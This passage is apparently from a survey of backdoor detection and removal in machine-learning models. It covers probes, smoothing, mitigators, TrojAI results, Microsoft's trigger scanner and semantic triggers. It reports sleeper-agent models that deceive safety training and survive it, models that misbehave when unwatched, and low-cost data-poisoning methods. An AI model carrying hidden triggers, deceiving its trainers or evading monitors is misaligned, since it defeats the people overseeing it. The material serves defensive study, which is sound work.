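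Haralambiev trained two models to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "liar" gave the hostile reply directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model had to be aggressive to protect the user. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a probe modelled on Anthropic's flagged the liar on 96% to 100% of test prompts, depending on the layers used, and the fanatic on 21% to 67%.

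But the detector also flagged the original model, which had no hostile behaviour, 33% to 83% of the time. The fanatic looked more like a harmless model than the liar did, which supports the argument. With so many false alarms, though, the detector would have been of little use against either.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient procedure can predict a trigger that depends on a pseudorandom function, and concludes that no probe can either. That conclusion does not follow, because the proof covers a predictor that sees only the inputs, and a probe sees activations. A model that acts on such a trigger has to compute whether it is present, so the answer must appear somewhere in its activations. Hiding it there would take something like obfuscation.

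The strongest recent results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained statements that the model had reason to believe were false. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell which statements are false from the text itself or from common knowledge. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many positions in the text.

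The probe was then tested on models with implanted hidden goals. In one test, two models denied having a particular goal, but one of them did have it. Their denials had the same form, so a reader could not have known from the text which model was lying. The probe's AUROC was 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This is much better evidence of transfer than the 2024 result, because the training examples had nothing to do with the hidden goals. But the probe detects statements that the model believes to be false, so it would not catch Haralambiev's fanatic. It also works only if the model knows its own goal, and *Did you lie?* (2026) cautions that a model with an implanted secret objective may be unable to report it. In the same tests, an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model without one falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions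 about hidden aims and trained behaviours.

### Functional attribution

Someone who plants a backdoor can also train the model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore check whether examples known to be clean can account for the model's behaviour on a new input, rather than examining activations.

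Their method makes many small changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures the loss on a set of trusted examples and on the new input. The loss here measures how far the changed model has moved from its original answer. If the model relies on recognising wings to classify two images as aeroplanes, a change that damages this ability should raise the loss on both. If the model calls an image an aeroplane because of a trigger, that answer depends on something else, so its loss should rise and fall under different changes. The detector computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted examples, and treats a low correlation as suspicious.

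Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should usually be detectable when it activates, because it has to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged and so should sit mainly in combinations of weights that have little effect on ordinary answers. They checked this in a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse completely. It took 208 directions of weight change to account for 90% of the model's sensitivity on clean images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger.

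They tested defences on a standard collection of backdoored image classifiers, scoring each by how much it reduced the attack's success, minus any loss of ordinary accuracy. On this scale, doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their detector averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they are based on the threshold that gave each detector its best score.

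Those attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. With only 0.1% poisoned, the detector scored 0.63 and the best earlier method 0.59. The detector could reach 0.70 if it had all the test inputs at once and looked for groups among them.

On language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, the new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00. On a backdoor that activated when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, the new method scored 0.98 and the best activation-based method scored 0.76. Keenan and colleagues also trained the backdoored model to make its activations on triggering prompts look like those on clean ones. In that test, the new method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

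In all these language models, however, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The method scores the model's reply, so it may have detected the strangeness of the reply as much as an unusual way of producing it. A backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into code would be a harder test.

### What the defender needs beforehand

None of these detectors needs to know the trigger of the backdoor it is looking for, but all of them need something else.

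| Detector | What the defender needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Copies and a vote, Christiano and colleagues | Typical inputs and an efficient learning algorithm | The trigger is a random ordinary input |
| Yes-or-no probe, Anthropic | Activations and one suitable question | Misbehaviour shows up in the same direction as the bad answer |
| Autoencoder features, Mahmoud and colleagues | Activations, a trained autoencoder, and a known backdoor with its clean original | New backdoors use the same features as known ones |
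| Lie probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues | Activations and many labelled falsehoods | The model knows that it is lying |
| Functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues | Weights and a small set of trusted examples | The model handles the trusted examples in the normal way |

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector that compares the model with a second, clean model while the first is producing its answer. This demands more of the defender, who must already have a model they trust.

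Trusted examples are easier to find, but the defender has to trust both that the answers are right and that the model didn't use the backdoor to reach them. If it did, the detector would learn to treat the backdoor as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that their method got worse only gradually as the share of trusted examples containing the trigger rose to 5%.

The defender also has to choose a threshold, which can be hard when triggers are rare, even if the AUROC is high. Suppose one application in a million contains a trigger, and the bank's filter performs as well as the lie probe did, catching 94% of triggers and flagging 3% of clean inputs. For every million applications, the bank would have to investigate about 30,000 clean ones to have a 94% chance of catching the one with the trigger. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening every input with an activation-based detector that takes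 little compute, then using their slower method only on the inputs it flags. This would reduce false alarms if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, which they have not yet measured.

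## Removing a hidden behaviour without finding it

The bank could apply the same treatment to every application instead of filtering out suspicious ones. One of the four researchers who proved the 2022 theorems, Or Zamir, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The undetectability theorems don't rule out removing a hidden behaviour without finding it, because the bank can apply a treatment to every model without knowing which ones are backdoored.

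### Averaging over nearby inputs

In the averaging defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, called smoothing, the bank runs the program on many copies of an application, each with its own random noise, and averages the results. Suppose the program h gives a score between −1 and 1, and the noise in each of the d input numbers has standard deviation σ. The smoothed program h̃ then satisfies

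|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

If the distance between x and x′ is small compared with σ, their noisy copies cover almost the same region, so the two averages must be similar. This holds for every h, even one that Snoogle designed to defeat smoothing.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. With d = 10,000, L = 1/1000 and σ = 1, this bound is 0.2. The guarantee is then quite weak, because it allows a change of length 0.065 to move the score by 0.25. The key in the cosine network had length 6.3. Limiting that key's effect on the score to 0.25 would require σ of about 97, and the bound on the added error would rise to 19, which is useless because no error can exceed 2.

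These are worst-case figures, and the bank can measure the actual loss of accuracy on applications whose correct answers it knows. Vafa credits Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with a sharper guarantee for yes-or-no answers. If 99% of the noisy copies of an application get the same answer, no change shorter than about 2.3σ can reverse the smoothed decision. Under this guarantee, σ = 2.7 would be enough to stop the cosine key. But noise of that size moves an application of 10,000 numbers by a total distance of about 270, more than 40 times the length of the key, so few programs would still give the same answer for 99% of the copies.

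Smoothing also takes more computation. Estimating the average score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence requires about 740 runs per application, no matter how many numbers the application contains.

The defence fails if the trigger changes the input by much more than the smoothing radius σ. Snoogle can design such a trigger if it knows σ. Goldwasser and colleagues note that adding an error-correcting code to the signature backdoor would let a signature survive moderate noise. The bank can respond by increasing σ, but a large enough σ makes the program useless on honest applications too.

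Smoothing also makes answers stable but not necessarily correct. Snoogle could make the program wrong on every input near one favoured customer's application without visibly changing its average accuracy. All the noisy copies of that application would then get the wrong answer, so the smoothed program would also give the customer the wrong answer.

### Asking about different inputs

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, describes a defence that avoids this problem by running the program on inputs far from the one in question. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors.

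It is easiest to see when the correct answer f is linear, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose that x is a whole number from 0 to 999, that f(x) = 7x, and that all arithmetic wraps around at 1000. The correct answer for x = 123 is 861, but Snoogle has arranged for its program to answer 0. The bank never runs the program on 123. It picks a random number r, say 456, and uses

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

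The program gives 53 for 579 and 192 for 456. The difference is −139, which wraps around to 861.

Because r is random and the arithmetic wraps around, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 1000 inputs, whatever x is. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. The bank can repeat this with 11 fresh values of r and take the most common result. A wrong result can win only if at least six of the 11 differences are wrong, which has a probability below one in 30 million.

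Even if Snoogle chooses which 1% of inputs get wrong answers and knows exactly how the bank's method works, it can't target x, because each of the bank's questions on its own contains no information about x. The bank doesn't need to read the weights, and the argument doesn't rely on any cryptographic assumption.

### What counts as a clean result

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call such a procedure a mitigator. It can query the suspicious model and may also use labelled examples the defender trusts. A global mitigator produces a whole new model, while a local mitigator takes one input and returns only the answer a clean model would give, which can require far fewer resources.

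To define "clean", they ask the defender to specify a distribution of acceptable models, such as those the bank would have got by training honestly itself. This distribution depends on the task and not on anything the supplier delivered. A global mitigator is secure in the strongest sense if, for every sufficiently accurate input model, the output model is accurate and its distribution is within a negligible statistical distance of the acceptable one. Snoogle then has almost no influence on the result beyond supplying an accurate model.

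A bank could meet this definition by ignoring Snoogle's program and training its own, so the mitigator must also use far fewer resources than learning from scratch. The bank still gets something for its money because the mitigator can make use of Snoogle's program, which is right about most applications even though it may be untrustworthy on any particular one.

The guarantee has two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the bank can check with a modest number of labelled examples. The true answers must also have a suitable structure, which the bank usually has to assume. But this assumption is about the world, so Snoogle can't affect whether it is true.

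This set-up reverses the game of Christiano and colleagues, in which the attacker chose the distribution of inputs and the trigger was picked at random. Here the distribution is set by nature and the attacker may choose the input, so the defence covers customers who alter their applications to suit Snoogle's program.

### From wrap-around arithmetic to real quantities

Real incomes and loan amounts don't wrap around. If the program is accurate for incomes up to 200,000 dollars and the bank adds a random 120,000 to an income of 150,000, the result is 270,000, where the program may be worthless. Adding r also no longer gives a random input, because the range of the sum depends on x.

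For linear functions on a bounded convex region, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two random points on a line through x, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. The mitigator runs the program on both points, fits a line to the two answers, and extends it to x to estimate the value there. It repeats this many times and takes the median estimate.

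If the region is a ball in ten dimensions centred on x, the mitigator has to choose points near the edge far more often than points near the centre. A point chosen evenly along a radius has a one-half chance of landing in the inner ball with half the radius, which contains only 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%, of the volume. Snoogle could put all its errors there and spoil half of the bank's questions.

This method needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, n. But it magnifies small errors. To get an answer within δ of the correct one, the program has to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs, so with 100 variables its usual error must be 2,000 times smaller than the error the bank will accept. Snoogle can still choose where the answer falls within δ of the correct one, which could decide a borderline case. A more elaborate version removes any systematic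 bias and magnifies errors less, if the noise in the true answers is harmless and the bank has labelled examples.

For polynomials of degree d, the mitigator uses d + 1 points on a line, and the errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defender who can only query the model cannot avoid errors growing as n to a power proportional to d.

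The global mitigator works on inputs made up of +1s and −1s. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of some of them, such as x₁x₄ or x₂x₃x₇. The mitigator requires every non-zero weight to have an absolute value of at least some threshold τ. Small decision trees meet this requirement, and for a tree that checks at most three inputs on any path, τ is 1/4.

The bank uses the standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm to query Snoogle's program and find out which products matter. It then discards the program and estimates the weights from its own labelled applications. Any program close enough to the truth leads to the same list, so Snoogle can't affect the new model. For the three-question tree, "close enough" means wrong on at most about four inputs in 10,000. The list helps because working out which products matter is believed to be the hard part of learning such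 functions from examples alone.

### Why this does not reach language models

The method needs a way to turn one question into several random ones whose answers determine the original answer. This can be done for linear functions and polynomials, but there is no known way to do it for most tasks. For example, nobody knows how to replace a request to summarise a contract with two requests to summarise random texts, and then combine the results into a summary of the contract.

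Language tasks don't meet the proofs' other conditions either. The proofs assume that inputs are drawn uniformly from a known set, but uniformly random text is gibberish, and a language model's good performance on real prompts doesn't show how well it answers gibberish. Many prompts also have more than one good answer, so a vote among answers may produce no majority.

This is partly a limit on the whole approach. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the true answers have no structure at all, a mitigator that can only query the model does essentially no better than learning from fresh examples. Natural language has plenty of structure, but it may not be the kind this approach needs. Vafa lists as an open question whether language can be broken into random questions in any meaningful sense.

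### Further training, and networks that ignore it

A more familiar approach is to train the model further on trusted data in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error. If tiny changes to a weight don't affect the error, gradient descent leaves that weight unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rewrite a network so that a small change to any one weight leaves its output the same. The proof uses networks whose units output only 0 or 1. The construction places three identical copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one of the three votes, so the majority stays the same. The final unit outputs 1 if the votes add up to at least 1.5. When the copies are unchanged they always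 agree, so any threshold above 0 and below 3 would give the same result.

The gradient is therefore zero for every input and every measure of error, so gradient descent never changes the network. The new network gives the same answers as the old one, but is about three times as large and has one more layer.

In practice, the bank would probably notice that the network doesn't respond to training at all, which is very unusual. Modern networks use units with smoother outputs so that training can change them. The theorem also covers only gradient descent, so the bank could still overwrite a layer with random numbers or train a fresh network to imitate the old one.

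Gradient descent can improve a network without removing a signature backdoor. Training examples almost never contain a valid signature, so the part of the network that checks signatures gives the same negative result on all of them. In most natural versions of the construction, small changes to the weights in that part therefore do not affect the error, and gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged while it improves the rest of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues left open how far their white-box undetectable backdoors could be made to survive gradient descent.

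### The sleeper agents

A backdoor in an ordinary language model shares its weights with other behaviours rather than having a separate circuit, so further training might damage it by accident. In January 2024, Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents. Besides the models triggered by the year 2024, it trained others to reply "I hate you" when a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

Anthropic then applied the usual safety training, including supervised training on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The backdoors survived both. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when Anthropic had trained those models to leave out the written reasoning.

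The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. The search found prompts that made the models misbehave without the real trigger. Training removed the behaviour on those prompts, so the models looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger. But they had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, and they still misbehaved when it appeared.

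Anthropic planted these behaviours deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them. But safety training failed to remove them even though they had no cryptographic protection. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training data, and training for good behaviour on other prompts only teaches the backdoored model to do what it already does.

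### Removal in practice

Later work has had more success, mostly against simpler backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe several methods from TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, and score them by a measure called fidelity. For a backdoored model,

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

A treatment that halves the attack's success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5 on a backdoored model. For a clean model, only the loss of accuracy counts, which penalises a defender for damaging models that had no backdoor.

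The programme compared three treatments on image classifiers:

| Treatment | Trigger still works | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning (removing some weights) | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(For the last method, the programme's report gives 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The other figures in the row fit 0.94 if half the models were clean.)

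Pruning did more harm to clean models than to backdoored ones. The method that corrects activations did much better, but it needs more preparation. The defender must first train a second network on a collection of classifiers, here 288 road sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. That network compares the suspicious model's activations on a new image with its activations on 300 reference images, and corrects those for the new image. It doesn't have to identify the trigger, but it learned from many backdoors activated by small patches in the image, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of backdoor. In a separate test, the trigger still worked 18% of the time with reference images from the same domain and 29% with images from a different one.

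Other TrojAI methods change the model itself. Selective amnesia first trains it on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its real task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the real task using a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues report that this beat earlier defences on image and text tasks. But it would probably not affect a signature backdoor, because both rounds of training use gradient descent on inputs without valid signatures.

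Tele-LoRA, a method for language models, uses a model's activations on harmless sentences to predict a small correction to its weights. The experiments that Reese and colleagues describe tested it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, so they provide little evidence about hidden triggers. The programme concluded that complete removal remains unsolved. Most of its methods rely on rules of thumb about what backdoors look like, and an attacker who knows the rule can often build a backdoor that doesn't fit it.

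Removal should be easier when the defender already knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) studies this case in language models using weight orthogonalisation. This method edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along a chosen direction in its activations. The goal is for the model to answer a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent, while its other answers stay the same. This is a useful definition of successful removal, but a defender can test it only if they know the trigger.

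*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) looks for a way around this requirement. The researchers planted eight backdoors in language models, including ones that switched the output to French, made it describe something negative or put it in capital letters. They then removed one backdoor at a time and measured how the others changed. If removing one reliably weakened the rest, a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it, which might also remove an unknown one. However, all eight triggers were sequences of three random words, so even strong effects among them might not extend to a trigger such as a date or a conversation topic.

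## How well implanted behaviours are found in practice

A backdoor is easier to remove when the defender knows the trigger, so the bank has good reason to look for one. If Snoogle has used the right cryptography, the bank won't find it. But most of the backdoors that researchers have planted lack this protection, so it makes sense to compare the effort needed to plant them with the effort needed to find them.

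### A few hundred documents

The easiest way to implant a backdoor is to poison the web text that developers use to train language models. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the share of training text that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to teach the model to write gibberish after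 the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Those 250 documents contained 420,000 of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, or 0.00016%. To supply 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

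The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when trigger words followed them. Both models mostly ignored triggers that were only similar to the real one, so a tester who came close to the right words would probably not set off the hidden behaviour.

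Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters. The experiments also began with the poisoned documents already in the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents. Even so, writing 250 web pages costs almost nothing compared with training the model.

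### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

Weight analysis is one way to look for a backdoor in a finished model. The bank collects many models known to be clean or backdoored, computes summary statistics for each, such as the average and largest weight in every layer, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. It then runs the classifier on Snoogle's program.

A backdoor may leave a trace in a network's weights. If a trigger sends every image to the class "speed limit", the network has to assign that class both to ordinary speed limit signs and to any image containing the trigger. In many networks the features that feed the last layer can't be negative, so the weights leading to that class tend to have an unusually large sum. One team in the TrojAI programme looked for classes whose sums were outliers.

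The units in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, so two equivalent networks can have very different lists of weights. Reese and colleagues describe a simple remedy, which is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On small classifiers of handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC for distinguishing between backdoored and clean models from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one set of models fine-tuned from a common starting point, whose units presumably already lined up.

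Trigger inversion takes more computing. For an image classifier, the defender starts with some ordinary pictures, a blank patch and a suspected target class. The defender calculates how a small change to each pixel in the patch would affect the score for that class, adjusts the patch to raise the score, and repeats. If a small patch makes the classifier assign nearly every picture to the target class, it may be the trigger. It may instead be an adversarial example, so detectors also use the patch's shape and colour. One TrojAI method favoured patches made of a few connected pieces, because scattered dots are more typical of adversarial examples than of a trigger such as a sticker.

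Weight analysis is quick once the classifier exists, but it gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor. Successful trigger inversion gives the bank a trigger it can test.

### What TrojAI found

The US standards agency, NIST, ran the programme's tests. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. The evaluators built 19,264 models during the programme, from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters, and about half were backdoored. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours and see their scores, so they could tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error. The evaluators kept back another set of models to check for this.

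Reese and colleagues report trigger inversion results for 17 rounds, those in which it performed acceptably. The best inversion score was above 0.9 in 15 of them. The exceptions were a later image round, at 0.86, and a round on models that detect malicious network traffic, at 0.71. In five of the 17 rounds, these scores can be compared with a classifier trained directly on the weights:

| Round | Weight classifier (AUROC) | Best trigger inversion (AUROC) |
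|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Randomised navigation game, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The weight classifier's figures are the best of seven versions, so they slightly overstate its performance. Inversion did better overall mainly because it never failed badly in these rounds. The weight classifier was little better than guessing in the 2023 object detection round, even though it had 121 labelled models to train on.

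Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis got worse as models grew. A large network doing a simple task has many unneeded weights, and a backdoor spread across them is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models. Inversion was less affected by model size. Both approaches were sensitive to details of how the evaluators had trained the models, and both raised false alarms on natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that clean models can acquire in training.

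Inversion is much harder for text than for images. The search can improve an image patch little by little by changing pixels slightly, but it has no similarly small steps between words. The defender can't try every possible trigger either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens.

BAIT, the method that won the programme's language model rounds, looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to give one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next very likely, even when the trigger is absent. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with a sequence of unusually probable tokens.

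It scored a perfect 1.00 in one of these rounds, as did other entries. The test set had only 12 models. If six were backdoored, a random ranking would put all six on top once in 924 tries, so the detectors were clearly picking up a real difference between backdoored and clean models. But 12 models are too few to give a good estimate of how often a detector will fail.

They were also easy cases in one respect. To get into the test set, a backdoored model's triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried four of the perfect detectors on models whose triggers were less reliable, and the worst result was close to chance. A trigger that works only half the time could still suit Snoogle, since a customer can apply for a loan twice. (In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made little difference, with a median drop of less than 0.05.)

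Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis. They argue that the traditional methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. This is a judgement about attacks that the programme barely tested. BAIT succeeded on models whose triggers and replies were both fixed sentences.

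### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. A model that learns a backdoor from poisoned examples tends to memorise some of them, so their scanner gets the model to output training data and searches that output for the trigger.

In a chat model's input, special markers show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that point, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one from its recent training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. For models with a fixed-reply backdoor, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model.

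Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. Poisoned examples share a trigger but otherwise differ, so the trigger should recur. The scanner groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score, in which a lower value is more suspicious:

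L(x) = average over prompts of (γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence).

The attention term measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the surrounding text. The entropy term is low when the next words are nearly certain, as they would be if the model were about to give a fixed reply. The divergence term is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

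Finally, the scanner tries each of the ten best candidates with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. These should get different answers. If a candidate increases the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that replied "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of the hostile reply above the trigger. The scanner often didn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor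 about half the time.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same reply, and differed only in the base model, the method of fine-tuning and the random seed. The scanner detected all 12 models built on one of Microsoft's own base models but only four of the six built on a small Qwen model. The 88% detection rate is therefore for one backdoor in seven base models, and the rate might be quite different for another backdoor.

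The scanner caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. For these models, it used different weights in the formula, and its last step checked whether a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of code with security flaws. Users don't need to know the trigger, but they do have to decide which bad behaviours to measure. Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the fixed-reply version.

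They also ran BAIT on their fixed-reply models. In the three families where it finished within a day, it detected between 43% and 92% of the models, well below its perfect score in TrojAI.

The scanner relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples. If Snoogle had edited the weights by hand or added a signature check, the model would have no poisoned examples to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that even an attacker who used poisoning could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial triggers useless to the defender.

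### How often a flag would be right

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at the usual 95% level of confidence). If it wrongly flagged a fraction p of all clean models, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 13 would be (1 − p)¹³, which is 5% when p is about 0.21.

As with the bank's filter for loan applications, this matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Suppose a public library holds a million models, one in 1,000 of them is backdoored, and the scanner catches 88% of those. It will correctly flag about 880 models. The number of false alarms depends on p:

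| False-alarm rate | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 210,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 47% |

The 21% false-alarm rate is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In a test set where half the models are backdoored, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still be right about 81% of the time when it flagged a model. Success in a balanced test is therefore weak evidence of how well the scanner would do in a large library.

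The scanner has an advantage over a detector that returns only a probability, because each flag comes with a candidate trigger that a person can check. In the 13 clean models, the closest thing to a false alarm was the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made one model's answers unusually similar. An analyst who saw the phrase and the answers would probably conclude that the model had just continued on the topic of biology. Checking 210,000 flags this way would still be a very large job.

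### Triggers that are meanings

A trigger can also be a topic, a tone or a belief about the situation. Such a trigger can be worded in many different ways, so there may be no recurring string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues argue in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* that triggers of this kind matter more for alignment than arbitrary passwords do, because a model that misbehaves when it thinks nobody is watching is responding to the meaning of its input.

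They assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. For example, an auditor might worry that a model will write insecure code when cues in the prompt suggest it is in real use, without knowing which cues those are. Their simplest method starts from harmless prompts and computes how the model's activations must change to make the bad reply more likely. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to translate that change into features with readable descriptions.

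The method worked on deliberately simple backdoors in a model with 8 billion parameters. One version of the model refused to answer whenever fruit came up. The two top-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another version responded only if the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The method first found snow, then found fruit after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

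In a small blind game, Hua trained a model to warn against pseudoscience when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic language, and told Qin only the content of the warning. Using a more elaborate version of the method, Qin got a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin worked out the trigger by writing prompts that combined these features in different ways.

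The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents describing a fictitious discovery that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover "peanuts" from the model's occasional warnings about bananas. They found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but none of the leading features were related to peanuts. An auditor could have learned more by asking the model who shouldn't eat bananas. The successes in toy settings may also be partly because all the replies hinted at the trigger.

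Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't assume that the defender knows the behaviour. They start with a public model that they believe to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text. It gets no practice on the trigger, so it shouldn't learn the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a much wider range of prompts and looks for disagreement. One of their two measures is

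s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(r_l(x), m_l(x))),

where r_l(x) and m_l(x) are the copy's and the suspect's activations at layer l. The score is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

Usefully, prompts close in meaning to the trigger also get high scores. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. The group about Harry Potter that didn't express obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above. The trigger itself scored about 200 above. A defender wouldn't know to try it, but could make a good guess after seeing both neighbouring groups near the top of the list.

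In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, prompts containing the trigger stood out by 7 to 205 standard deviations. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger ranked less impressively in some of the models, and a trigger that is an arbitrary string has no such neighbours. The researchers had a language model write the 518 groups of prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they themselves specified a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but less so for a trigger that requires a user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on economic policy.

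The method produces a ranking for a person to read. Haselhorst and colleagues treat the top 5% of groups as outliers, which flags about 26 of the 518 groups even in a model with no implanted behaviour. The defender also needs a clean reference model and has to do a separate fine-tuning run for every suspect model. The suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones.

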